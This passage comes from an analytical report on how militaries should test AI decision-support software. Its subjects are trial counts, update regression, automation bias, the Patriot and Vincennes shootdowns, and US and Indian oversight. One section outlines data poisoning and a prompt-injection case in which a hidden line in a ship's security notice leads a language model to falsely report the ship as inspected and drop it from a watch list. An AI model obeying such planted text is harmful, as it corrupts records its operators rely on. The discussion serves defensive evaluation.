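The last level is the mission result, such as how many smuggling ships the navy intercepts. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the smuggling ships in held-out data. At sea, 85% of the reports it needs arrive in time, watchkeepers follow up 60% of the correct alerts, and patrol vessels reach half of those ships before they escape. The navy then intercepts 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 23%, of the smugglers. Improving the model from 90% to 95% would add about one percentage point, while persuading watchkeepers to follow up 80% of the correct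 alerts would add almost eight.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends revising the measures as testers learn more (CNAS, 2025). A good mission result doesn't prove that the software worked either, since a patrol using it may have found smugglers because an informer telephoned.

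### Why recommendations are hardest to validate

Testers can compare a description, an alert or a forecast with what turns out to be true, but they can't test a recommendation this way because nobody sees what would have happened if the commander had chosen differently. For example, if the software recommends sending the northern patrol vessel rather than the southern one, and the northern vessel seizes the cargo, the southern vessel might have seized it too.

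Comparing the cases in which officers followed the software with those in which they overruled it does not show whether the software works, because the two groups of cases may differ in difficulty. Suppose officers succeed 90% of the time when they follow it and 50% of the time when they overrule it. They may have overruled it mainly on stormy nights, when every plan would have done badly.

A fairer method is to choose at random between two plans when officers consider them about equally good. This is acceptable for patrol routes, but no commander could justify it for strikes. It is also slow. A navy would need about 385 decisions under each plan to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one by the usual statistical standard. At one decision a day, that would take more than two years.

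Testers can check the parts of a recommendation more easily than the whole. They can check whether a vessel had enough fuel, whether the forecasts behind the plan were calibrated, and whether the commander approved the value given to each outcome. They can also ask experienced officers to rate plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them. Judges in the Air Force's DASH trials made a similar assessment when they decided whether plans were workable, although a workable plan may still be worse than an untried alternative.

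### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean result would be surprising for such an unreliable system, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$. The number of trials they need is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

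To show with 95% confidence that the software fails less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 trials with no failures. For a failure rate below 1%, they need 299. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same calculation and gives 2,995 trials for 0.1%. If any trial fails, testers need more.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
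|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A buyer who accepts 90% confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that learn by trial and error, gives a figure of about 45 trials, all without failure, to show that the failure rate is below 5%. It also notes that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the maximum allowed, so testing a system that only just meets its requirement can be very expensive.

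A short test that finds no failures can be misleading. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts on average. A test of 313 prompts, the size of one public benchmark, would produce no harmful answers 73% of the time. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand argued in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

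Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often people use the system and on the consequences of a failure. Across 13,000 targets, that rate would mean 130 wrong sites.

How precisely a test can measure a detector's miss rate depends on the number of relevant ships in the test. If a detector watches 20,000 vessels and finds all 20 relevant ones, the test shows only that the miss rate is below about 14%. The other 19,980 vessels provide evidence only about false alerts.

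Officials usually leave this out when they set accuracy requirements. Major General V.T.S. Varaich of the Indian Army's information systems directorate told the news agency ANI that the accuracy of software for detecting deepfakes (fabricated images, sound or video) "has to be more than 99.5%", according to Asianet Newsable. Demonstrating 99.5% accuracy would take 598 trials without an error, which is feasible. But a program that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate on the 20,000 ships. A useful requirement would limit misses and false alerts separately and state the conditions in which the limits apply.

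### Repeated runs and unfamiliar conditions

The formula requires independent trials, which means that for a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't change the probability of failure in the next. Suppose testers run the freighter scenario 300 times with small random changes. The software will probably fail every run if it misreads the radar station's time zone and pass every run if it doesn't, so the 300 runs provide little more evidence than one.

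Running each of ten scenarios 30 times gives testers 300 results. If success depends entirely on the scenario, they have only ten independent trials, and seeing no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 26%. Repeats are still useful for language models, whose answers vary from run to run, because they show how often a model fails in a given scenario, though not how it would do in a different one.

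AI companies often mix up runs, tasks and attempts in their published figures, or at least make it easy for readers to do so. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared test results from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks after allowing 30 attempts at each. Google, in its report on Gemini, allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty. The paper concludes that none of these counts can simply replace the number of independent trials in a statistical calculation.

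Trials also need the same mix of conditions as real use. If all 299 took place in clear weather, they would provide little evidence of how the software performs in the monsoon. To show a failure rate below 1% both near the coast and in the open ocean, in both the monsoon and the dry season, a navy would need 299 failure-free trials for each of the four combinations, or 1,196 in total.

Some kinds of failure will not appear in testing. Testers can estimate the chance that the next case will show a new kind by counting the kinds they have seen only once. If six kinds each appear only once in 300 varied cases, that chance is roughly 6 in 300, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this chance that stays valid while testing continues. The researchers checked the limit by repeatedly sampling from 4,961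 recorded sessions whose failures they had already classified, so they knew the true chance. A navy would not have that figure to check against, and its limit would hold only while conditions stayed the same.

### What an update does to the evidence

Test results for one version of the software are evidence about an updated version only to the extent that the two behave alike, even if the old version completed 299 trials without a failure. Even a small change can matter. For example, if a developer adjusts the scale of a detector's scores, the same alert threshold may let through twice as many ships.

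Testers can rerun stored cases to check whether an update has broken anything that used to work. This is called regression testing, and the Department of Defense tells testers to automate it as far as possible. Testers can also run the old and new versions on new data and have people examine only the cases where the answers differ. If the versions agree on 980 of 1,000 cases, people need to examine only 20. This comparison will miss any errors that both versions make.

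This comparison also lets testers reuse some of the old evidence. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ. If the old failure rate is below 1% and the versions differ in fewer than 1% of cases, the new failure rate is below 2%. If each of those limits has 95% confidence, the combined limit has at least 90%. The combined limit rises with every update, so after several updates the testers need to run new trials.

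Tests with people are harder to repeat than automated ones. If each of 299 trials takes a watchkeeper half an hour, one round takes about 150 hours, and repeating it for monthly updates would take nearly 1,800 hours a year. The update schedule can therefore determine how much testing is possible. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) asked for arrangements that allow American forces to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. That is plenty of time to rerun automated tests but leaves little for a serious trial with users.

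### Where the test cases come from

Simulation is the cheapest source of test cases, and the only safe one for many dangerous situations. It can also help during operations. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), by Corbett of the U.S. Army Cyber Institute, describes a prototype that would let commanders simulate courses of action within the Army's new command system, because current command software lacks that ability. Early experiments found both benefits and practical constraints. If testers use the same simulator to generate and evaluate plans, any plan that exploits the simulator's errors will pass. They need a second simulator, or at least a different model of the enemy.

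Testers can avoid inventing sensor data by replaying past operations. They feed stored reports to the software in the order they originally arrived, including the late ones. They have to remove corrections made afterwards, since these would give the software information that nobody had at the time. A language model's training data may also include accounts of the operation. Replay works well for testing tracks, alerts and short forecasts, but much less well for recommendations, because the recorded enemy cannot respond to a different plan.

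A headquarters can also run new software alongside its existing work, with the output hidden so that staff make their usual decisions. Testers then compare those decisions with the software's output. This uses live data at little risk, but the relevant cases may be rare. If 20 smuggling ships pass in three months, collecting 59 takes about nine months. Testers also need another way to find out which ships were smuggling, or they cannot tell whether the staff or the software was right.

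Exercises help because the organisers know which boats the watchkeepers should find. A navy can send out its own boats to behave like smugglers and count how many are found. But 59 approaches by the same crew using the same trick are much weaker evidence than 59 independent trials, so crews need freedom to invent their own tricks.

Monitoring software after fielding can reveal changes that earlier tests did not include. The manual calls for systems that detect shifts in incoming data, alert people to problems and return to an earlier version. All of this requires good records. The U.S. Army's 2025 memo on its Next Generation Command and Control prototype warned that the Army could not see what users were doing. Monitoring finds a fault only after people have begun to depend on the software, so it is a poor substitute for testing when one mistake could kill somebody.

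### Attacks on the model

The calculations so far apply to failures that happen by chance, but an enemy will look for inputs that cause failures. If each hostile input has a 1% chance of causing a failure, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one. An attacker who finds an input that works can use it again.

An attacker can poison the training data. A smuggling network might do this without access to the computers, by sending innocent boats along an odd route for months until the model treated the route as normal. An attacker can also design inputs to fool the model without altering it, as an army does with camouflage and a ship does with false AIS signals.

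Language models may also treat text in a document as an instruction. Ships bound for India e-mail their security notices as files, and a crew could hide a line in one telling the model to describe the ship as already inspected. The software would then give a false summary, and if it had permission to change records, it could also remove the ship from the watch list.

Defenders can record where training data came from, compare one sensor with another, and prevent a model that reads outside documents from changing records or sending orders. There are few measured results for military systems. When Stein and colleagues added artificial camouflage to training pictures, their detector's score recovered less than half of what it had lost to real camouflage. No comparable test of defences against poisoned data or hidden instructions appears to be public for Maven or for India's systems.

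*R-BED* recommends running the same tests with a defence on and off, then estimating the defence's effect cautiously. Suppose 90 of 300 attacks succeed without the defence and 6 of 300 succeed with it. Based on these rates, the defence stops 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Using the highest plausible success rate with the defence and the lowest plausible rate without it, testers can claim only about 85%.

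The paper also warns against assuming that two defences fail independently. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% will get past both if their failures are independent, but 10% will if both miss the same attacks. Without evidence about the overlap, a buyer can only be sure that no more than 10% will get past both, so the defences have to be tested together.

The American manual requires testing against poisoned data, deceptive inputs and other attacks, but sets no pass mark. It excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature, so it largely doesn't cover attacks that use hidden instructions.

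The gap is becoming more important. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (programs that choose their own sequence of steps) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that current test methods rely on assumptions about how a system will behave, and that the design of agentic systems weakens those assumptions. For example, if an agent can consult different databases each time it runs, testers cannot easily list in advance the sequences of steps it might choose.

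### India's framework for trustworthy AI

India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework and guidelines on 17 October 2024. General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, and DRDO head Samir Kamat presented them in New Delhi (DRDO, 2024). DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group developed them, according to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*. Chauhan said that AI systems must work as intended and resist attack.

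The framework has five principles. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) lists reliability and robustness, safety and security, and transparency, and the law firm JSA names fairness and privacy as the other two. These cover most of the right subjects, but a vendor can fail on reliability only when someone has defined it with a number, a set of conditions and a method of measurement.

Public descriptions of the framework do not give such thresholds, and no published evaluation seems to apply it to a named system, though the armed forces may use it in private. India has a Defence AI Council for strategic guidance and a Defence AI Project Agency to help the services adopt the technology (Gowri, 2025). These bodies could set thresholds and collect results. Outsiders would learn more about the framework from a redacted summary of one evaluation than from a longer list of principles.

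### American rules and the people to apply them

The United States has published more detailed rules, but it has cut the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created that office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in service or in tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had previously had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of good systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

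Staffing figures vary because some sources count people and others count posts. The tables in the U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The testing office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for reasons other than staffing. That works out at about three programmes per civilian post before the staffing cut, nearly six just after it and about four by January.

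The partial recovery in numbers may not have restored the lost knowledge. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both congressional armed services committees complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, writes that the Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. Foreign buyers also lose reports that could have shown how American systems performed outside their makers' demonstrations.

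The office responsible for the Pentagon's principles on responsible AI is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Six projects had identified risks in operational use, which is what testing is meant to do. More worryingly, officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after fielding. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

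### What the buyer of a system like DeepDarshak should require

The Indian Navy could begin by writing down which waters and kinds of ship the software is meant to cover, how many false alerts a watch team can handle in a day, and how many relevant ships the software may miss. Otherwise, a vendor can choose whichever measure makes its software look best.

The Navy should then supply a secret set of recorded voyages from Indian waters, including monsoon traffic, fishing fleets and false AIS positions. The set should also include at least 59 independent cases of the behaviour that matters most, or 299 if the Navy wants to show a miss rate below 1%. People who have not seen the software's output should label the voyages. If there are too few real cases, the Navy will have to send out boats to stage some. Testers should report results for the staged cases separately, since staged smuggling is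 probably easier to detect than real smuggling.

The Navy could ask for a replay test of the assembled system in which testers delay some reports, duplicate others and cut the link to a radar station. The display should show the gap, and the stated confidence should not rise when the same report arrives twice. Watchkeepers should then use the software at one station for several months, with planted errors and a comparison group. If the software recommends patrols, the vendor should have to show what would change each recommendation.

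Testing by people outside the company also matters. Many methods from AI research are inadequate for defence purchases because one organisation develops the system and another tests it, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024). A contract can help by giving testers access to the model, its training data and a record of every version. It should also let the Navy refuse an update or return to the previous version. A start-up like Crimson Energy may not be able to afford all this, so the Navy would have to pay for much of it and lend the boats.

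### Does testing delay useful tools?

The American strategy of January 2026 predicts a race in military AI, says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. It sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Hegseth said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

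Lengthy testing has drawbacks. While it continues, officers go on using spreadsheets that also contain mistakes and that nobody requires to pass 299 trials without error. The developer may also have replaced the version being tested before the tests end. Even GAO wants weapons to arrive sooner, and *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that it made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies with that aim. But one of the leading practices GAO found missing was involving testers early, which is different from removing them.

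How long to test the software before releasing it depends on what it does. Software that summarises aircraft movements can go to its users after a few days of checks if they can correct its mistakes without harm. A tool that proposes targets needs far more evidence, because nobody can undo a strike. The claim that the enemy will not wait applies to both, but a month's delay to the summarising software means some extra staff hours, whereas skipping tests of the targeting tool may kill people other than its users.

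Much of the delay is also avoidable. A computer can test the software on 299 recorded voyages in an afternoon. Collecting and labelling the recordings takes months, but the Navy can do that while Crimson Energy is still writing DeepDarshak. If the Navy starts only after delivery, the software may well sit unused for most of a year.

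## When people rely on the software too much or too little

A system that passes its tests can still lead to poor decisions, depending on which of its recommendations people accept. Reliance is appropriate when users accept correct output and reject incorrect output. Automation bias leads people to accept incorrect output, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct output even when they have evidence that the software does better than they do. In a brief for CENJOWS, *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, Shaw (2026) calls automation bias an emerging operational risk for India's armed forces.

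### When review makes results worse

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and reviewers at a headquarters check them all. They replace 3 of the 10 wrong ones with right ones, but they also replace 9 of the 90 right ones with wrong ones. That leaves 90 + 3 − 9 = 84 right. The headquarters would have done better to accept all 100 unread, which would also have saved the reviewers' time.

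The reviewers agreed with the software in 88 of 100 cases. They accepted 81 of the 90 correct recommendations (90%) but rejected only 3 of the 10 wrong ones (30%). The overall agreement rate does not show this problem, so a headquarters has to measure how often reviewers accept correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones separately.

If the software is right in a share $a$ of cases, and reviewers correct a share $c$ of its errors and spoil a share $f$ of its right answers, the final accuracy is

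$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,c.$$

Review improves on the software only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If the software is right in 90 of 100 cases and reviewers change 9 of those right answers to wrong ones, they must correct all 10 of the software's wrong answers to be more accurate overall than the software alone. If they correct only 3 of the 10, they can change at most 2 of the 90 right answers to wrong ones.

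| What reviewers do | Wrong answers corrected (of 10) | Right answers spoiled (of 90) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Perform as in the example | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| Correct as many, spoil fewer | 3 | 1 | 92 |
| Correct every error, spoil as many | 10 | 9 | 91 |
| Send the 12 doubtful cases to a better-informed analyst | 3 | 0 | 93 |

The ratio rises steeply as software improves, from 1.5 for software that is right 60% of the time to 99 for software that is right 99% of the time. Almost any competent analyst can improve on a poor system, but improving on a very good one requires reviewers who hardly ever overrule it when it is right.

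The last row of the table is optimistic because it depends on the second analyst getting all 12 cases right. But it shows why reviewers need a way to say "not sure". They narrowed 100 cases down to 12 that deserved more work, even though their own replacements did more harm than good.

The score also gives every error the same weight. If the 3 corrected errors were strikes on occupied schools and the 9 new errors were missed chances to hit empty depots, any decent commander would prefer the results that scored 84 to those that scored 90.

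### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, respond to advice in a simple military task. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more. They had 10 seconds for the easier pictures or 7 for the harder ones, which also hid more of the aircraft's features.

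After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing, and they chose at random whether its advice was right. In the other rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

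People changed their answer in 23% of the cases where they could. After AI advice, their estimated chance of switching depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

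The curve measures switching rather than error, so someone who corrected a mistake on good advice counts the same as someone who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. A further analysis comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using an algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

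Participants also did little better than chance at the task, getting 2.65 of the five practice pictures right on average when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to almost anyone, so some of the switching was probably sensible. The high end of the curve may also be based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge of AI at random, so people who know a lot about it may be more careful in general.

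### The same test at West Point

In 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

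On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These shares are low partly because the advice was wrong in only about half the trials. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

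Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were 236 volunteers from the 529 the course director invited, and they took the test three years after the civilians. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. The adjustment should remove most of that difference, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

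The study's other main finding, that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, is harder to accept. It is based on both groups rejecting right advice in about 45% of trials, reportedly counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets who each saw five easier pictures, with AI advice four times in nine, would produce about 524 trials with or without a contradiction, which is close to the 516 counted. The advice should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them. Many of the "rejections" may therefore have come from cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

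The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. Adam Stein, who studies nuclear safety reviews, warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) that when the software flags nothing, reviewers take that as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system simply can't detect the problem. A naval watch team that investigates only flagged ships is at least as exposed to this error as to the other kind.

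### Time pressure and claims of testing

Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers more often on the harder pictures, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from AI. Time pressure may be one cause, because participants had 7 seconds for these pictures instead of 10. But the harder pictures also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shorter deadline from that of poor visibility or boredom. A three-second difference is also a weak test of how an officer would act with one minute instead of ten.

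Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points across the full public sample. But cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that description, whether the adviser was a person or a program. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust.

The cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew, but the researchers had set the description independently of whether the advice was right. A vendor could get the same response from officers by putting "extensively tested" on a screen, even if it wasn't justified. An error rate, along with the conditions in which testers measured it, would give officers a better basis for judging the advice.

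Highly accurate software may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If a reviewer handles 48 recommendations in a shift and 99% are right, an error comes along about once every two shifts. A reviewer who finds errors that rarely will probably look less closely at the next recommendation.

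### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning from a mission on 23 March. A battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether the aircraft was an Iraqi missile.

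The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to consider each target. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

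Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in most tests. But those nine missiles and two aircraft make eleven targets, of which 18% were friendly. Rare targets cause the same problem for ship alerts. Operators who trusted the system had learned to do so for a war with many more missiles.

Having a person approve each shot did not solve the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET brief (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), reports that in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a wrongly identified aircraft. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training relied on rote drills rather than judgement.

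The operators also had little to check the software against. The radio equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", in the Defense Science Board's words. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation, because an unbiased operator with one minute to decide and no second source of information might well have fired too.

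The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or casualties. A slower procedure would have put some of that success at risk.

### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate sensor data, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

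The airliner was climbing, and Captain Will Rogers received correct reports of its altitude until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a member of his team reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others also believed this, though perhaps not independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first mistaken report.

The F-14 label came from a radio identification code that an operator picked up and the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport. The equipment did not automatically follow the selected target, so the operator had to move its search range by hand as the airliner flew on.

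Both CSET's brief and the cadet study say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew disregarded this. The official record doesn't support that. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis had the correct altitude, but people misread or misreported it. The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion because there is no sign that anyone saw the aircraft was climbing and chose not to believe it.

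Crowe doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, was heading straight for the *Vincennes* and did not answer warnings. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Rogers had less than five minutes. Crowe was defending a Navy crew and put most of the blame on Iran, but his point about time is plausible, so correct altitude reports might not have saved the airliner.

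He made the modest suggestion that the Navy consider showing the word "ascending" or "descending" next to an aircraft on the large display, so that nobody would have to work it out from changing numbers during a gunfight. He also wanted specialists to redesign the displays for rapid decisions. A headquarters can make this kind of change without first determining whether its officers trust the software too much or too little.

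### Would a glass box help?

Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, the Indian Army's deputy chief, wants commanders to see how software reaches its conclusions. "The black box has to become a glass box," he said in March 2026, according to RNA Media's *Commanders Must Be Technocrats* (2026). He also warned that a system with 90% accuracy shouldn't operate automatically, because the other 10% is too dangerous. The system in the worked example is also 90% accurate, and human review lowered that accuracy.

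A reviewer needs to see the software's reasoning to find flaws in it, but explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that overly simple or demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Getting users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently worked best.

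Suppose software flags a freighter and gives the reason as "stopped broadcasting AIS for two hours near a submarine cable". A watchkeeper may feel that he has checked the alert when he has only read the explanation. He would learn more from a line showing that three other ships disappeared from AIS in the same area at the same time.

An explanation based on the software's data also can't include what that data is missing. In Shinghal's example, a system detects movement in a conflict zone and identifies it as enemy troops because its data doesn't show that civilians are evacuating through the area. The commander pauses to ask, "What does the system not know?" Asking that question would probably prevent more mistakes than seeing how the algorithm works, since its steps would look logical even though the answer was wrong. Displaying the age of the data, the gaps in sensor coverage and the plan's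 break-even point would help a commander answer the question.

### Showing uncertainty and judging first

A displayed probability helps only if it is calibrated and people respond to it. The aircraft experiments provide little evidence of whether people do respond, because participants heard a general description of the adviser and never saw a confidence figure for a particular picture.

People can also ignore warnings. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to CSET's brief. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, commanders set aside alerts that target records were out of date. When a warning can be dismissed with a click and doing so is usually harmless, people soon dismiss it out of habit. Blocking approval until someone attaches a recent image would be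 harder to ignore, but it would also slow down the many cases in which the record was fine.

Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Stein argues that routinely seeing AI output first changes how people review, gradually and in ways they find hard to notice. This is plausible, but the aircraft experiments don't test it, because everyone in them judged first and there was no comparison group. They do show that judging first doesn't fully solve the problem, since the civilians still gave way to wrong advice in about 18% of the trials that contained it.

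If an independent judgement takes five minutes, judging 100 recommendations takes more than eight hours. A headquarters could require one for every strike but only for a random tenth of patrol recommendations, which would take 50 minutes for every 100. That sample would not prevent many errors by itself, but comparing people's answers with the software's would show where they disagree, and later evidence might show which was right.

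### Training and the Indian Army's handbook

In late 2025 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, released an *AI Handbook for Military Leaders*, which The Statesman (2025) describes as a practical reference for commanders at all levels. According to Organiser, it explains machine learning, distinguishes AI from simple automation, and covers ethics and working with machines. It also warns about biased data and algorithms that fail in unfamiliar conditions. NATO commanders have a similar guide, *The JAPCC AI Handbook* by Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), which focuses on using AI rather than building it.

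Such handbooks are useful because an officer who doesn't know that a model can fail in snow won't ask whether its training data included snow. But Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate AI background followed AI advice most often, so a short introduction could lead a sceptical commander to rely on the software too much. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was only about five percentage points and nobody tested the effect of teaching people. It is still a reason to treat a handbook as the start of training.

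Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different professions and errors, but neither shows that senior officers are safe from such mistakes.

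Training on the particular tool is more promising. Officers could work through recorded cases where it was wrong, with feedback after each one, until they recognise the conditions in which it fails. CSET's brief recommends qualification standards for users and suggests that organisations may need to requalify them. Requalification makes sense after a major update, because an officer who has learned one version's weaknesses may expect the new version to fail in the same conditions.

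Instructors can also keep planting errors after the system enters service, provided they remove any that reviewers miss before someone acts on them. This keeps errors from becoming so rare that people stop looking, and it lets the headquarters estimate the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers catch 18 of 60 planted errors, the rate is about 30%, and the headquarters can work out how few right answers they would have to change wrongly before their review did more harm than good.

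### Practising without the tool

People lose skills that they don't use. Most of the evidence comes from aviation. Kahn and colleagues explain in the CSET brief that automation has made flying safer but has left pilots with fewer occasions to take control in complicated situations, so their ability may be weakest when they most need it. A watch team that has let software match every track for a year could be in the same position when jamming cuts its connection.

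People who lose the skill to do a task also have trouble judging whether a program has done it well. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The skilled participants switched about 20% of the time for the well-tested algorithm and 16% for the other, while the unskilled ones treated both much the same.

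A headquarters could have each team work one shift in ten without seeing the software's recommendations. The team might miss something on that shift, so a supervisor could watch the hidden output and step in if it shows a serious threat that the team has overlooked. Comparing the team's decisions with the software's recommendations afterwards would show how well the team copes alone and how much the software adds. If the gap grows over the year, either the software has improved or the people have got worse, and a test on old recordings would show which.

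### What a human in the loop can secure

An approval step can record who accepted a recommendation, which may matter for legal responsibility. The step improves the decision only if the reviewer has enough time, information from outside the software, and real authority to refuse.

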